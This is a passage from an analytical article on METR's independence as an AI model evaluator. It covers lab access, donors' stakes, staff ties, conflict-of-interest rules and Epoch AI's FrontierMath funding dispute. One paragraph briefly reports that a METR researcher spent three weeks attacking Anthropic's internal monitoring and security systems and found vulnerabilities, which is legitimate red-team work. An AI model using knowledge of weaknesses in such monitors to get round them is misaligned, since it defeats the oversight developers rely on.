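Barnes acknowledged in the fundraising post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that several labs gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models.

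Still, the tokens probably give companies only limited power over METR. If Anthropic stopped providing them, METR could pay the normal price for Anthropic's public models or switch to a competitor's. Transluce also accepts free computing and promises to disclose it. METR could easily go further by publishing an estimate of what its tokens are worth and which companies supply them.

### Dependence on access

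METR cannot buy access to models that companies have not released. It needs their permission, and they can withdraw it.

This dependence has grown with METR's recent work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. That is about a sixth of METR's staff. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

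Gyges rejects the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, and the bank cannot opt out. Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". Gyges also thinks METR is far too small to monitor a company with thousands of employees.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critical blog posts about AI evaluators, sees a similar problem. In the second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he imagines an evaluator who worries about not being invited back unless the report is glowing. Refusing money does not remove that worry.

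METR has conceded part of this argument. It wrote on its earlier homepage that evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments about access, and that it did not yet have them. It has also asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, but Gyges blames METR for not correcting it.

METR has some protection from pressure by AI companies. It has worked with five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), so no single company controls all its access. It sometimes tests models after their release without involving the developer. A company that had publicly invited METR to test its models would also attract attention if it ended that access after an unfavorable report.

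METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't simply flatter the companies that give it access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. It later reported similar findings about OpenAI. But companies have good reason to welcome this kind of criticism, because they can use it to fix their systems. METR would give stronger evidence of its independence if it published a conclusion that delayed a profitable release and then kept its access.

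### Donors with a stake in AI companies

METR's ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors, who may have much more money at stake. Tallinn, the clearest case, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Eric Schmidt, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences is on METR's donor list, also invested. So did Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which METR does not list as a donor. Any of them may have sold or given away shares since. Gyges now describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business, so even a small remaining stake could be worth more than METR will ever spend.

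Tallinn's potential conflict was most serious in 2023. The team, then still part of ARC, had just tested Anthropic's Claude when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn, Anthropic's lead investor two years earlier, give it $3,247,000. That was most of the funding known to be earmarked for the team. There is no sign that this influenced the results. The team reached the same conclusion about Claude as about GPT-4, a competitor's model, and the fund's recommenders had a large part in deciding the grant. Tallinn's role is now much smaller.

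Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that, across the field, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an environmental watchdog with similar links to BP and Shell.

The comparison is partly fair, but it overlooks a difference in motive. Tallinn funds many organisations that work on the dangers of AI, and a donor who fears a catastrophe has a reason to want accurate warnings about Anthropic, as well as a financial reason to want good news. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger, so it would help if METR disclosed its major donors' stakes in the companies it assesses.

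Gyges also claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, passed through RAND. If Gyges means Open Philanthropy's September 2025 grant, this looks like a misreading, because that grant was for RAND's own work on Canary. Gyges admits he has no proof of a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR.

### Staff, spouses and the conflict of interest policy

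Many objections to METR's independence concern personal ties more than money. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Karnofsky, METR's former adviser, is the best-known example. METR disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president while he was advising the organisation, and he now works at Anthropic, according to Gyges. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that had raised Karnofsky's marriage and Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC, one commenter wrote that METR did not count as an independent organisation, but could not name any organisation better placed to do the work.

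A newer case concerns METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026), an Axios article, reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, the ARC researcher, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. He may still have been discussing the post while the investigation was under way. Curi also reports that AI companies and safety officials defend such ties more generally by saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating their models.

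METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. In a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR asks its staff to judge whether a conflict is serious by writing down the full details and imagining them published. The conflict is serious if a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

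METR also reports against AEF-1, a standard that it helped to develop with the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman found two METR cases that this question misses:

- One evaluator on METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
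- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. METR did not mention the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR disclosed the job talks in the review, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the standard would have let it omit them. But METR's policy puts mitigation before disclosure, and the simplest mitigation would be to take someone who is negotiating with Anthropic off a review of Anthropic. That would be hard for an organisation of about 35 people, but METR's $71 million in new commitments would make it much easier.

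### What happened when Epoch AI took OpenAI's money

Epoch AI's experience shows what METR avoids by refusing company money. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. Epoch AI had put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2 percent. The public learned only after OpenAI's announcement that the company had paid for the benchmark.

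Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 announcement.

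A contractor complained publicly that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

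None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch AI altered a score. Epoch AI was free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. The damage came mainly from the secrecy, along with OpenAI's ownership of the test and access to its answers. Epoch AI was partly responsible for the secrecy. It later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contractors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before OpenAI, so without company money the benchmark might have been smaller or come later.

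By refusing such commissions, METR avoids having a client that owns its tests, but it still has to keep companies' secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and that they refer to it by a codename. Anthropic's right to require redactions also limits what METR can publish, and it comes with the access whether or not anyone pays. METR could reduce the risk of a similar dispute by publishing the terms of each access agreement and marking every redaction.
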